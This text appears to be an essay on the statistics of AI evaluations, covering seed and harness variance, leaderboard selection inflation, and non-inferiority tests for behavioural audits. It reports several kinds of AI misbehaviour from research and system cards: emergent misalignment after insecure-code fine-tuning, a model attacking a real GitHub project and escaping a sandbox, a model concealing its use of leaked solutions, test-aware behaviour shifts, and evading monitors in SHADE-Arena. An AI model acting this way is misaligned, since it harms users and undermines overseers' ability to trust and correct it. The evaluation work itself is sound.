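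Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they spent weeks building new training sets and comparing the results. Eventually they trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, even though decoding involved no random sampling. This 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been attributing to data or training methods.

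One model scored 35.6 on logic, while the other two scored 54.0 and 56.2. The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary noise. That model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of the gap may come from formatting rather than reasoning.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the usual sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. They seem to get this ratio by comparing the 7.7-point range with that margin. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the seed SD of 4.4 is about two and a half times as large. But an SD estimated from three runs is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

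The 7.7-point range is also too lenient as a cut-off for other comparisons. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds, the gap between single runs of two recipes has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it would need to exceed about 12 points to be significant. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe. A 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

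The researchers withdrew five conclusions about accuracy. In a separate check, carefully selected training examples produced a score of 69.5 and randomly chosen ones 69.0. With only one run of each, this comparison could easily miss a benefit of several points, so it doesn't justify their conclusion that data selection does nothing.

One conclusion about accuracy held up, though with some doubt. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that were later trained on ordinary conversations as well averaged 66.7. A permutation test across the 15 training runs gave p = 0.0008, but the runs used different versions of the training data. When the researchers shuffled the labels only within each version, the p-value rose to 0.125. This stricter test allowed only 16 arrangements, and its smallest possible p-value was 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant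 at the 5% level.

The findings about the models' reasoning text were much more reliable, because the effects were large enough for three runs to establish. On 1,000 Greek questions, the original Qwen model never reasoned in Greek, while all three retrained models almost always did. Their median reasoning lengths were between 132 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the original.

Seed effects can also be small for behaviours closer to those in alignment tests. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models under three seeds and tested them for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did, but the pretrained model influenced the pattern of biases much more than the seed or the fine-tuning data did. A seed SD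 measured on Greek accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the seed SD for sycophancy.

### Neighbouring checkpoints as a substitute for new runs

Training a large model many times is expensive. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, suggest estimating noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run, which developers often save anyway. Their two measures are

noise = (SD of one model's scores over its final checkpoints) / (average of those scores)

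signal = (highest score − lowest score among a group of models) / (average score of the group)

Suppose the models in a group score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%. If one model's last checkpoints also average 45%, with an SD of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10/0.5, or 20.

To check whether noise between the final checkpoints could substitute for noise from the random seed, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their training data. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise had a correlation of about 0.91 with noise from initial weights and 0.93 with noise from data order.

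These correlations show that the same benchmarks tend to be noisy by either measure, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If the seed SD were always three times the checkpoint SD, the correlation would be perfect, but the checkpoint SD would still be far too small to use in its place. An evaluator therefore has to compare the checkpoint SD with the SD from a few real reruns before using it in the formula above. Neighbouring checkpoints also share a seed, so averaging them doesn't remove the seed's effect. If a run converges on a bad behaviour, as the low-scoring Greek model may have done, all its final checkpoints could have the same problem.

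The ratio was designed to predict whether small experiments give the right answer about large models. For example, a developer might train two small models on different datasets and use the better dataset for an expensive model. Heineman and colleagues measured how often the ranking of small models matched the ranking of billion-parameter models trained on the same 25 datasets. The rankings matched more often on benchmarks with higher signal-to-noise ratios (a correlation of 0.79), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. However, when the researchers forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models, their errors tended to be larger on benchmarks with more noise, measured as variation among the larger model's final checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65).

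Changing how a test is scored can raise the ratio. On a mathematics benchmark, counting exact answers gave a ratio of 1.9, and the small models' results predicted the better dataset only 51% of the time, about chance. Scoring the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer raised the ratio to 88.6 and the success rate to 90%.

A high ratio doesn't show that two close variants differ. Adding a very weak model to the group raises the ratio, just as it raises the reliability coefficients of generalizability theory. The ratio is useful for choosing a benchmark, but the evaluator still needs a standard error for the gap between the two variants.

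### Is seed variation the right standard?

Wang objects to the way Heineman and colleagues, among others, judge a gap between models by how much scores vary across seeds. Wang writes that seed variation is intuitive but "does not correspond to the statistical standard". The standard is whether one model would still score higher on a new sample of questions. Two models that differ only in their seeds can meet it, for instance if training fails completely with one seed.

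Wang tested this on many pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. If the seed made no real difference to ability, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Two of the Greek models scored 68.7 and 76.4. If the sampling margin is ±3.4 points, their gap is about three standard errors even without pairing, so the second model is very probably better on questions of this kind. But both came from the same recipe, so the recipe explains none of the gap. A user choosing between the two models should count the seed's effect as part of the difference, while a researcher studying the recipe should count it as noise.

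Heineman and colleagues, with good reason, measured the noise between checkpoints separately from the error due to sampling questions. On some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no test BoolQ, they found large changes between checkpoints but little sampling error. An evaluator who looked only at sampling error would be overconfident about which training data was better. Conversely, low seed noise on a 20-question test wouldn't show that a model's lead would hold on 20 new questions. A claim that one training recipe is better on questions in general has to allow for both kinds of noise.

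### Emergent misalignment under two seeds

The distinction matters for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is a recipe claim. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested it on 12 open models, fine-tuning each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds for all but one model. A judge scored the models' completions of 240 sentences for alignment, from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored for six of the models.

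| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

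Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent only when it is significant under both seeds. It met that standard in two models and was significant under only one seed in three others. Insecure code would have seemed to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct slightly better aligned if they had used only the second seed.

Counting significant results can exaggerate how much seeds disagree. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two effects differ by 0.95 points, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 for that difference. The seeds may well have had the same true effect, with one result falling on each side of the significance threshold. The evidence of a real seed effect is stronger for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where the difference is 0.70 points and the standard error is about 0.25. The p-value for that difference is about 0.005, although this is the most striking case among 11 models.

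Significant results with two seeds don't settle the recipe claim either, because each p-value concerns one pair of finished models. DeepSeek-V3.1's two effects average 3.74 points with a standard error of 0.68, but two values leave only one degree of freedom, so the p-value is 0.11. Across all 11 models with two seeds, a model's two effects differed by 0.6 points on average and never by more than 1.4. Seed variation is therefore an unlikely explanation for an effect of 3.74 points, though it could more easily explain an effect of half a point.

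*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also reports an unclear contrast in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Versions trained on the same kind of code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the expected order. Blocking certain patterns of internal activity during fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Without the block, models trained under three seeds gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and with it the rate fell to zero.

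Two runs of a recipe can differ in their training data as well as their seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A claim about one fixed dataset needs several seeds, and a claim about insecure code in general also needs several datasets, because even a hundred seeds on one dataset can't show how much the effect depends on its examples.

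## Terminal-Bench and Chatbot Arena: differences that depend on the test setup

A company choosing between two finished models can ignore training seeds, but the gap it measures between them may still depend on how it runs the test. An AI agent works inside a harness, the software that supplies its system prompt and tools and controls the loop in which the agent acts and reads the results. A harness may suit one model better than the other.

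Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 tasks to complete in a computer terminal. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Messing's wider intervals, which include the model-by-harness interaction, separate none. Neighbours in a long ranking tend to have similar scores, so the best and worst models may still be easy to tell apart.

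The benchmark has changed since then. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents (rank correlation 0.958). Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.0.

### What a test under one harness leaves out

Messing estimates that the model-by-harness interaction has an SD of 3.5 points. As with shared prompts, only the interaction remains when both models run under the same harness. The 95% margin from this source alone is

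1.96 × √(2 × 3.5²) = 9.7 points

Averaging the gap over six harnesses divides the margin by √6, to 4.0 points. Running more tasks or trials under one harness doesn't reduce this margin. Task sampling and rollout noise add to the error.

The 3.5-point figure pools 17 models from different developers, but a change of harness may affect two releases of one model in similar ways. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual workflows, reports pass rates for two Claude releases and GLM-5.1 under several harnesses. The table shows the gaps in pass rate under Claude Code (Anthropic's harness) and Codex (OpenAI's).

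| Gap in pass rate, in points | Claude Code | Codex | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 minus GLM-5.1 | +13.8 | −8.3 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 minus Claude Opus 4.7 | +12.6 | +8.6 | 4.0 |

GLM-5.1's pass rate varied by less than a point across four harnesses, while both Claude models did much worse under Codex. Changing the harness therefore reverses the comparison between GLM-5.1 and a Claude model but barely affects the comparison between the two Claude models. The two harnesses compared here gave the Claude models their highest and lowest scores, so most other pairs would produce a smaller reversal. If two releases' interactions with the harness had a correlation of 0.8, the 9.7-point margin would shrink to 4.3.

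As with the creativity prompts, a pilot on the variants being compared is therefore safer than an estimate from a larger group. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses, and leaving out one model changed the estimated interaction between a different model and a harness from 4.6 points to 1.9.

### Harness effects and time limits

Studies disagree about how much harnesses matter. *How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another test in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness. Neither result measures the interaction between model and harness, which determines how much a gap between models changes with the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also notes that studies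 that swap whole harnesses run each combination only once or twice, so some of the spread they report is rollout noise.

Small tests can also miss real effects. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. But 8 points is only four tasks out of 50, so the test had little chance of detecting an interaction of the size that Messing estimates. The number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per solved task differed much more clearly, by a factor of up to 40.

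Some harness effects come from the limits an evaluator sets, so two evaluators who use the same harness with different limits are running different tests. On the corrected version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2, another harness, lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agent a larger budget for each task closed the gap, and they concluded that the model had lacked time rather than ability. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual RAM on 227 SWE-bench problems, scores rose by 1.54 points.

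### A user who has already chosen a harness

A company that runs all its agents in Terminus 2 needs no allowance for other harnesses. If model B works especially well in Terminus 2, the company will benefit from that, and adding 9.7 points of uncertainty would hide a real advantage. A researcher who wants to know whether B is the better agent in general is estimating a different quantity and does need the allowance.

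NIST's AI 800-3 guidance (February 2026) makes the same choice explicit for test questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call its two estimands benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). They tested 22 models on three benchmarks to show that the two need different intervals.

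Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose model B leads model A mainly because it always solves six database tasks that A never solves. Repeating the benchmark would confirm B's lead, so the difference in benchmark accuracy is real. But another set of 89 tasks might contain only one database task, so the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is much weaker.

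How much the two intervals differ depends on the test. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. The reverse was true on logic problems, so collecting repeated answers to each question does more to make a score precise there.

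The same reasoning applies to harnesses. In a hypothetical example, B beats A by 6 points after five attempts at each of 89 tasks under one harness. Task choice and rollout noise each contribute 2.4 points to the standard error of the gap, and the interaction has an SD of 3.5, as in Messing.

| Claim | Harnesses tested | 95% margin | Is a 6-point gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better on these 89 tasks in this harness | 1 | ±4.7 | Yes |
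| B is better on similar tasks in this harness | 1 | ±6.7 | No |
| B is better on similar tasks in similar harnesses | 1 | ±11.8 | No |
| B is better on similar tasks in similar harnesses | 6 | ±6.4 | No |

The last row assumes five attempts at every task under each harness. The published Terminal-Bench intervals are appropriate for the claim in the top row. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as a lower limit on uncertainty, which is good advice for anyone making one of the broader claims.

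A company that commits to one harness can drop the allowance only if the test used that harness. Suppose it uses Claude Code but reads a leaderboard based on Terminus 2. How each model interacts with Terminus 2 affects the published gap, and how each interacts with Claude Code affects the gap the company will see. These four interactions give a margin of 1.96 × √(4 × 3.5²), or 13.7 points, compared with the researcher's 9.7.

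*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters on nine agent benchmarks, using the generalizability coefficient, which is 1 when a ranking contains no error. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, the coefficient would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

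These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the estimated agreement between two harnesses' rankings is 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The data show that more tasks can't replace more harnesses, but are too sparse to measure precisely how unreliable the rankings are.

### Why coverage fell as the matches increased

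Collecting more data under one setup can even make an interval more misleading. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. To test the effect of replacing the voters with AI judges, Messing had three judges score 4,676 past matches, each under five wordings of the judging instructions. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true value.

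With 100 matches, a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained the true value about as often as it should. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time. The interval accounts for random variation in which matches were sampled, which averages out as matches accumulate, but not for the judge's bias under that wording, which stays the same. Adding matches therefore narrows the interval around the wrong value.

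A rough calculation reproduces the fall in coverage. The true value was 38.9%. If each match counts as a win or a loss, and the leanings of the 15 combinations have an SD of just under 1.4 points, coverage changes as follows.

| Matches | Width of the 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 94% |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 points | 78% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 49% |

Messing's wider interval kept its coverage at 95% or more. It was somewhat too wide for this target because it allowed for judges and wordings outside the study, while the true value was an average over the 15 combinations in the study. Averaging over judges and wordings also made the verdicts agree more often with human voters. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated replies from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly.

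### The best of 27 noisy scores

A developer can also take advantage of noise by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained or how it chose the variant it published.

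Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Some will score above their true level by luck and others below it, and the highest score will probably belong to one of the luckiest. Its published score is then too high, even though each score was unbiased before the developer chose among them. If K variants have the same true score and independent noise, the expected inflation is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

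where σ is the SD of the noise in one score and each Z is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the first few variants.

Chatbot Arena reports scores on the Elo scale, where a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of matches and a 45-point lead means winning about 56%. Messing estimated how many points a developer would gain by publishing the best of 27 variants.

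| Who decides the matches | Gain in the 4,676-match sample | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges with five wordings each | 32 | 7 |

The sample had a median of 163 matches per model. The projection uses 3,464 votes, the median for a model at its launch on the real leaderboard. That is about 21 times as many, so the noise from human voting falls by a factor of about 4.6. With one judge, much of the gain remains because more matches don't average out the noise from the judge and the wording.

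The 41-point gain assumes that the developer can exploit the choice of judge and wording as well as the luck of the matches. A leaderboard that fixed the judge and wording for every entrant would leave less to exploit. On the real Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people vote, testing 27 variants is projected to inflate scores by 10 points. Messing also writes that it inflates Chatbot Arena scores by 56 points, but that figure applies to a single AI judge on the small sample.

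In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the roughly 12 points that Messing's noise level and the formula above would give.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a much larger gain, which they put at about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten variants in another. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find a better model is part of a benchmark's job.

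That distinction is important, but luck can still change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The 17-point gap is indeed only about one standard error, but a developer who published the higher score would still have gained places by luck.

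### Testing the winner again

Retesting the top-scoring variant shows how much of its lead was luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 5 points, and so does the noise in each score. The winner's score will be about 14 points above the variants' average, of which about 7 points are real and 7 are luck. In a new test, noise is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, so its expected score is about 7 points above the average.

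This works only if the new score excludes the results used to choose the winner. If the developer chose the winner after 3,000 votes per variant and the leaderboard then adds 2,000 new votes, the combined score will still be about 4 points too high. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows private testing of several variants and calls a released model's score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

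The model in the new test must also be the one that users will get. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the leaderboard that the Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard then added the public version separately.

On a fixed benchmark, new rollouts on the same items remove only part of the inflation in the winner's score, because some items may have happened to suit the winner and would help it again. The evaluator therefore needs to score the winner on new items, or choose it on half of the items and score it on the other half. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did the latter repeatedly on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points, and by 0.73 points after a statistical correction for selection.

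Their correction is useful when new tasks aren't available. It draws many smaller samples of tasks, ranks the models on each sample and measures how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full set. The estimated inflation is the average excess, scaled down to match the size of the full set.

The top score on a leaderboard can be inflated even when every developer publishes every result, because the top position goes to whichever model scored highest. Xu and colleagues estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, shared by two of 173 models, was inflated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Those increases may still have been real, since the previous record was probably inflated too.

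Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on a safety test makes that checkpoint look better behaved than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints that all deceive users in 10% of scenarios, and each measured rate has an independent standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the ten rates will be about 6.9% on average. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports its original score, the developer will appear to have cut deception by almost a third, even though the checkpoint's expected rate on new scenarios is still 10%.

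## Claude system cards: deciding whether a new release behaves worse

Anthropic compares a new model's behaviour with that of earlier models in a system card, the technical report it publishes with each major release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but an improvement over Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

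These verdicts come from an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and probes the model under test, called the target. It can play the user, write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, or give the target a real computer in an isolated sandbox. It can also rewind the conversation and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then reads the session and scores it on several dozen behaviours.

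For the September card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model on about 2,100 scenarios, nearly two per scenario. The investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of it trained only to be helpful. Mythos 5 was also the judge, giving scores of up to 10. The audit has grown quickly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the card for April's Mythos Preview, lists 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios. It reports that model's average for misaligned behaviour as about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, which leaves little room for improvement, so small gaps between models are expected.

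Anthropic gives the size of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 only in a chart. The chart shows 95% intervals, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the caption how it calculated them. In the text, Anthropic describes gaps with words such as "slightly" and "similar". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions "a few minor regressions", and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Readers can't tell from these words how large a rise would have to be before Anthropic no longer called it minor.

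### The same scenario but different conversations

Two models in the audit start from the same scenario description, but their conversations diverge after the first reply because the investigator responds to what each model says. In a scenario where a user wants help with fake invoices, the investigator may invent a letter of authorisation if model A refuses, or ask for something worse if model B agrees.

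A paired comparison still works, with scenarios in place of prompts and sessions in place of rollouts. The investigator's choices are partly random too, which adds to the noise between sessions. They also depend on how the model responds, so an investigator that consistently pushes compliant models further will widen the gap between a compliant model and a cautious one. The audit therefore measures how a model behaves towards an investigator that reacts to it, which is a reasonable estimand but differs from behaviour on fixed prompts.

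A replay removes the divergence by starting every model from the same point in a recorded session. Anthropic did this after Mythos 5 attacked a real GitHub project during a test in July 2026. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one such point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A gap this large is unlikely to be rollout noise unless there were very few replays. But these replays all test a single item, taken from a session in which Mythos 5 had already gone wrong, and the other models might never have reached that point by themselves.

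### What the published intervals cover

A published interval gives the standard error of one model's average, but readers need individual session scores to split that error into scenario, interaction and session components.

The missing details affect how to interpret a small gap between models. Suppose scores vary with an SD of 1.0 between scenarios, 0.8 from the interaction between model and scenario, and 1.45 between sessions. Suppose also that each model has two sessions on each of 2,100 scenarios.

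| Quantity | Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One model's average | All sessions treated as independent | ±0.06 |
| One model's average | Clustered by scenario | ±0.07 |
| Gap between two models | Two clustered margins combined, no pairing | ±0.10 |
| Gap between two models | Paired by scenario | ±0.08 |

A reader who has only the two averages and correct intervals can work out the third row. Anthropic has the session scores, so it could publish the fourth row.

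None of these margins accounts for variation between judges. Scores from a single judge can't show how differently another judge would rate the gap. Anthropic tested whether its models grade more leniently when told that Claude wrote a transcript, and found a bias of 0.1 points out of 10 in Mythos 5.1. That bias would mostly cancel out in a comparison of two Claude releases.

Other intervals in the September card account for even less of the uncertainty. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It has 24 tasks, and Anthropic calculates the intervals by resampling attempts while giving each task equal weight. If success rates varied between tasks with an SD of 25 points, the choice of tasks alone would add a standard error of about 5 points, which these intervals leave out. OpenAI warns in its own system cards that resampling attempts on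 a fixed set of problems can make intervals too narrow. Anthropic also reports each model's best result over several attacker prompts, so these scores include some upward bias from selecting the highest score.

Even a correct interval applies only to behaviour in the audit. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how treating the situation as a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

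A difference in how often two models suspect a test could by itself create a gap in their measured misbehaviour. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of sessions when they don't suspect a test and in 2% when they do. If one suspects a test in 32% of sessions and the other in 43%, their measured rates will be 7.4% and 6.6%. The second model will look better, although the two would behave identically in real use.

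### Showing that a release is no worse

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real and harmful. In one test in the September card, the solution to a coding task was hidden in files the model could read. Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models. Anthropic rightly explains that these differences are not significant "due to the small sample size".

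Anthropic was less careful with a "within-noise" result on a sensitive-content measure, which it left out of a draft of the alignment assessment. When a review it had requested from Mythos 5 flagged the omission, Anthropic replied that it had left the result out because it was within noise. If that means the interval included zero, it could also have included a rise that Anthropic would want to prevent.

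To support a claim that a release is no worse, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest rise in bad behaviour that would be acceptable. The test starts by assuming that the true rise is at least that large. The new release passes only if the data rule this out:

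estimated rise + 1.96 × (standard error) < margin

In an invented case, the average misalignment score rises by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04, and the margin is 0.10. The 95% interval, −0.03 to 0.13, includes zero, so the evaluator hasn't shown that the new release is worse. It also includes 0.10, so she hasn't shown that the release is acceptable. The table compares this result with three others.

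| Estimated rise | Standard error | 95% interval | Shown to be worse? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | No |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.12 to 0.18 | Yes | No, the rise exceeds it |

"Slight regression" ought to describe the third row, where the rise is real but too small to matter. Without the size of the gap and a margin, a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 belongs in that row or the first.

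In the first row, the evaluator needs more data, and the amount depends on the true rise. If there is no true rise, 80% power requires a standard error of 0.10/2.8, or about 0.036, which takes about 25% more scenarios. If the true rise is 0.05, only half the margin is left, so the evaluator needs about five times as many scenarios.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

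If we treat the scenarios as independent and ignore the pairing, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.9. Mythos 5.2 would just pass with a margin of 1 point and fail with a margin of half a point. Its lead over Sonnet 5.5 is about three standard errors and its improvement on Mythos 5.1 is about 17, so those two differences don't depend on such small choices.

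The burden of proof matters in the dispute over whether Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.2 doubles the speed of its AI research. Anthropic stated that it does not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the relevant estimate is a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate also concerns a somewhat different internal model. Because the interval includes 2, it can't support a confident claim that the speed hasn't doubled, though it doesn't show that it has.

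### Choosing the margin

An average score can stay within its margin even when some sessions get much worse. The average rises by 0.10 if every session becomes 0.10 points worse, but also if about 1 session in 90 goes from the lowest score to the highest. In an audit of 4,100 sessions, the second case would mean about 46 sessions with the worst possible behaviour. The evaluator should therefore also set a margin for the share of sessions that score above some serious level.

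Irrelevant scenarios dilute the average further. Anthropic's judge scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Suppose only 100 of the 2,100 scenarios give a model any chance to help with weapons. If the model became 2 points worse on all 100, its overall average would rise by only 0.095, which could be within the margin. For narrow behaviours, it is better to compare models only on scenarios that could elicit the behaviour, and to choose those scenarios before the audit.

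The choice of baseline also affects the verdict. If each release is compared only with the one before, with a margin of 0.10 points, five releases in a row could each pass while being 0.09 points worse than the last, and the fifth would be 0.45 points worse than the starting model. Comparing every release with the same reference model prevents this drift. Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, so it was a demanding baseline for Mythos 5.1. Against Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5 alone, the same scores would have counted as an improvement.

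An audit should also test the system that people will use. When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, an older model may take over the conversation. Anthropic tested the full system, including this fallback, in a smaller audit of about 720 sessions and reports minor regressions on several behaviours. These results are closer to what users experience but less precise, because the confidence intervals would be about 2.4 times as wide as in the main audit if results vary as much between sessions.

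### Sixty behaviours at once

The main audit in Anthropic's September card uses 60 measures, from sycophancy to self-preservation. If a new release were identical to the old one and the evaluator tested all 60 at the 5% level, about three would differ significantly by chance. If the measures were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 95%. Because all the scores come from the same transcripts, false alarms are likely to come in groups, such as an apparent rise in both fraud and cooperation with misuse. A group of related rises is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

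One remedy is to use the Bonferroni correction to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false alarm in the whole set. With 60 tests, it requires a p-value below 0.00083, or a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. This strict threshold misses more true regressions, which is a serious drawback in a safety test. If an uncorrected test would detect a true regression 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about 29% of the time.

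The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that the evaluator reports as real. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

0.05 × k / 60

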